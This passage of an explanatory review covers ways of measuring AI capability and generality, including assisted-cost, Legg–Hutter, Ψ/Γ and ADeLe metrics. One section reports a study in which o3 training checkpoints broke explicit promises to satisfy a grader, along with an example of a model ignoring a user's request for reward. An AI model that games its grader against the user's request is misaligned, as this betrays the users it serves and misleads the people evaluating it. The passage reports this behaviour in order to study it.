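The formula also has a problem when the prompter intends harm, because loss measures how useful an answer is to them. An answer that helps them do damage therefore counts as a success. Comparing how they do alone and with the model is still informative, but the safer result is that the model does not help.

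Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made this comparison in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2 percent completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the models.

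### The missing intent term

Moreno Casares and colleagues include intent in their account of alignment but then set it aside, on the grounds that "language models are not agents" and one can therefore assume they always "want" to do the task. This was a reasonable simplification for a program that continued text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if a grader scores them highly. A model trained this way may learn to pursue high scores instead of what the user asked for.

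Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of o3 saved during training. They made two copies of the same version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

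For a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The two copies started with the same abilities and faced the same task, so a difference in understanding or competence probably doesn't explain the gap. These versions had no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the percentages don't estimate how released models behave. But they undermine the assumption that intent can be left out because a language model will always try to do the task.

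The difficulty-based diagnosis would also be less reliable if the model didn't reliably try to do what the user asks. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data show that a grader rewards even numbers. The model explicitly disregards the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. On a plot of loss against difficulty, this would appear as a complete failure on about the easiest request possible, and it would look as if the model had misunderstood the request.

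## Generality: how the measure relates to formal definitions

A model that understands requests and tries to carry them out may still be useful for only a few kinds of task. Moreno Casares and colleagues define generality as "solving a range of tasks, up to some difficulty". They represent this range as p(μ), a probability distribution over the tasks people regularly face, where μ is one task.

Casares et al.'s equations cover only one task at a time, and their experiment used four tasks to represent all of p(μ). The paper gives no overall generality score.

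Calculating a total would require knowing how often people repeat a task, as well as the list of tasks and their probabilities, because a prompter devises a wrapper once and then reuses it. In the invented example from earlier, ten instances of one task cost 4.6 with the model and 6.0 without it. One instance each of ten such tasks would cost 10.0 with the model and 6.0 without it. In this example, the model is therefore less help to people whose requests are more varied.

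### Every computable environment

Formal definitions of general ability are older than GPT-3. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

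Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment rather than an everyday task, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

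There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. An agent that applies this principle well should score well on average. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others.

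*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the definition. The weights determine which failures count. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not favour human abilities, and even suggest that people might not score especially high on it. Moreno Casares and colleagues instead use p(μ), which gives weight to tasks because people need them done. Υ is also hard to use in practice because K can only be approximated, not computed exactly.

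Legg and Hutter's formula does not include a user. The agent learns what to pursue from a reward, because Legg and Hutter thought it was too much to assume that every agent understands language. Nobody therefore has to devise a prompt, and the agent has no request to misread. One could treat a person typing requests as part of the environment, but a program that simulates a person would presumably be very long, so that environment would have almost no weight.

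### Capability and generality as separate numbers

The phrase "up to some difficulty" refers to a metric that Hernández-Orallo, Loe and three others published in 2021. They sort tasks by difficulty instead of weighting them by complexity. For each level of difficulty h, ψ(h) is the proportion of instances that a system solves. The metric summarises the resulting curve in four steps:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

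M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. The moment, M, is larger when more of the successes are on difficult instances. For a given capability, M is smallest when the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and the spread, S, is then zero. If the system fails on some easy instances and solves harder ones instead, the spread grows and generality, Γ, falls.

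Here is an invented example in which difficulty runs from 0 to 4:

| System | Success rate | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% up to difficulty 2, then 0% | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |
| B | 50% at every difficulty | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A, misreading half of all prompts | 50% up to difficulty 2, then 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same capability, but only A is consistent. Knowing an instance's difficulty is enough to predict whether A will solve it, whereas B has a 50% chance of solving any instance, however difficult.

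The last row adds the 2022 paper's concern with the people who prompt the model. Suppose people write the prompts for A, and A misreads half of them at every difficulty and fails on those. The model is the same as before, but its measured capability falls from 2 to 1 and its generality from unlimited to 1. This combination of the two papers is only an illustration, and neither paper contains a formula for it.

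Generality is hard to interpret without capability. If A misread 10 percent of its prompts, Γ would be about 1.7, and if it misread 90 percent, Γ would be the same, because a system that nearly always fails is also consistent. The 2021 metric has a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1 and takes account of this:

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ · (q − Ψ))

where q is the highest difficulty. It gives 0.91 with 10 percent misread and 0.53 with 90 percent.

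Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors applied the metric to people, animals and machines. On a maze test with 496 people, the mean γ was 0.31, and about 13 percent of participants had a negative value because they failed more on the easy mazes. Another test involved continuing or completing series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall, but they missed simple series that followed other patterns. This made them less general than most people, which an average score would not have shown.

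### Independent of other test-takers, but not of users

The 2021 team wanted a measure that did not depend on who else took the test, unlike many methods from human intelligence testing. With those methods, adding many copies of one peculiar AI system to the pool can change the other systems' results even though their answers stay the same. Ψ and Γ require only one system's results and a scale of difficulty. They don't depend on other systems as long as the scale comes from the tasks themselves, such as the number of digits in a sum, and not from how many others solved them.

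The 2022 measure depends on a different population, the people who write the prompts, so recruiting more experienced prompters could change the result. Adding another model to the comparison changes neither a model's Γ nor its assisted cost, so the two approaches are compatible in that respect. But the assisted cost describes a model together with its users, as do the figures in the last row of the table.

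Whether this dependence is a flaw depends on what the score is used to decide. A developer comparing a new model's capability with the last one's needs to hold the prompts constant. An employer considering a model for its staff needs to know how those staff will prompt it, and a result from expert prompters could be misleading. A score that includes users should therefore come with a description of them, just as Ψ and Γ should come with the difficulty scale.

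### A value for each user

A year later, Schellaert and colleagues replaced the average over prompters with a separate value for each user. They call the idea human-centred generality, and define a model's value to a user h as

V_h(M) = Σ P(t|h) · P(p|t, h, M) · v_h(M, t, p)

In this formula, h is a person and M is the model. P(t|h) is the probability that this person needs task t. P(p|t, h, M) is the probability that they write prompt p for it, and v_h is how useful the model then is to them after costs. The sum runs over all tasks and prompts.

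Suppose a successful prompt is worth 1 and a failed one −0.5, for the wasted time. A person whose prompts succeed 80 percent of the time gets a value of 0.7 from the model. Someone with a 20 percent success rate gets −0.2 and would do better without it. As with the assisted cost, the average over such people depends on how many of each there are. Schellaert and colleagues accept that averaging over people can make sense, but want researchers to state which population they chose. The same applies to tasks, since a model may cover one group's needs better than another's.

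The probability of a prompt also depends on the model, because people learn what it responds to and change how they write. The 2022 equation omits this dependence. If the weaker prompter in the example learned to succeed 60 percent of the time, the value would rise from −0.2 to 0.4 with no change to the model. The usefulness term also includes drawbacks that the 2022 equations leave out, such as the time spent learning to use the model and the consequences of acting on an unsafe answer.

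The formula captures usefulness better than generality. Schellaert and colleagues' verbal definition requires that the user can complete a wide range of relevant tasks, but the formula does not reward breadth. A model that can only translate would have a high value for someone who needs only translation. The formula also omits difficulty, so V_h cannot distinguish a model that reliably does the easy tasks from one that succeeds unpredictably. It is also hard to apply because it requires a record of what a person needs and how they would ask for it.

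### Consistency and risk

Consistency matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on a system. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) treats generality, capability and control as separate factors in risk. It defines capability as the area under the success curve, generality as roughly how steeply that curve drops, and control as how little an agent's behaviour varies in situations where it is likely to succeed.

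Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that generality can either raise or lower risk. A system that is good at many kinds of task takes longer to check, so its safety is harder to guarantee. But a general system is also more predictable once the difficulty of a task is known, and they suggest using this to define a "safe area" of tasks. For system A in the table, that area would be every task below difficulty 2, and a user could skip checking those answers. System B has the same capability but no safe area.

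If A misreads half of its prompts, its safe area disappears as well, because even the easiest request is as likely to fail as to succeed. Moreno Casares and colleagues call this feature of the curve an understanding gap. Measuring generality without users could therefore lead people to trust a system with tasks that it would often get wrong for them.

A system that succeeds predictably can still be unsafe, since it can be reliably good at something harmful. Burden and Hernández-Orallo add that more capable systems may solve hard problems in unexpected ways, with side effects that are difficult to foresee.

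Casares et al. illustrate control with an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a pit. Risk is the probability that it falls in. They argue that more control means less risk, because the agent makes fewer stray moves. But their definition measures control only on grids where the agent nearly always succeeds, while risk covers all grids. An agent could move perfectly on the grids where control is measured and still walk straight into a pit on all the others. The claim therefore needs a further assumption about what the agent does when it is likely to fail.

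### Scoring the model without its users

Much of the recent work on general ability still tests models alone. Of this work, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is the closest to the 2021 metric, and Moreno Casares, Burden and Hernández-Orallo helped develop it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Questions are rated on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written criteria, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

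The researchers then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This is usually equivalent to the area under its success curve, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, so it corresponds closely to Ψ. Like Ψ, it does not show how steeply success declines.

These profiles can explain results that seem contradictory. One small DeepSeek model solved 90.5 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, but only 13.3 percent of those in the hard part of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, and a typical GSM8K problem demands 2 on that scale. Typical problems in the hard part of OlymMATH demand 4 or 5 on some scales.

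ADeLe can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's secondary authors notes that the method was only marginally better than a fine-tuned language model at telling successes from failures. ADeLe's probabilities were much more accurate, with a calibration error of 0.022 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.075 for the fine-tuned model. The team also plans to measure tendencies such as deception, which would address the question of intent that the 2022 paper set aside.

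One ADeLe scale is based on how long a competent person would need for the task, but no scale covers the time a user needs to explain the task to a model or check its answer. The questions come from benchmarks and are already complete. Zhou and colleagues leave more realistic evaluation with users for later, and describe better benchmark testing as a prerequisite for it.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do produce a single score. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten areas, each contributing up to 10 percent of the score. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which also guided the choice of tasks for the GPT-3 experiment. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on the test and GPT-5 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the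 ability to keep learning new information.

Equal weights are easy to understand but hard to justify. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however high its other scores. Researchers also disagree about what to test in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory and speed a tenth of the score each, while Zhou and colleagues consider such categories not very informative about AI.

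The right weight for each ability depends on the user's work. GPT-5 would score 97 percent if only general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, but 27 percent if only working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing did. Neither figure would measure how well a particular person could prompt the model, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

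Tests without users are cheaper and easier to repeat than trials with people, and they can keep up with new models, which trials have struggled to do. They are also better for some dangerous abilities, because a model poses a risk if even one skilled person can get it to help with an attack, whether or not the average person can.

However, these tests are not enough to determine whether a model will help its users. In the medical trial described earlier, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone, and testing only the models could not have revealed that gap. Researchers could measure the gap more systematically by giving a model the same graded tasks twice, once with complete instructions and once with prompts from ordinary users, and comparing the two curves.
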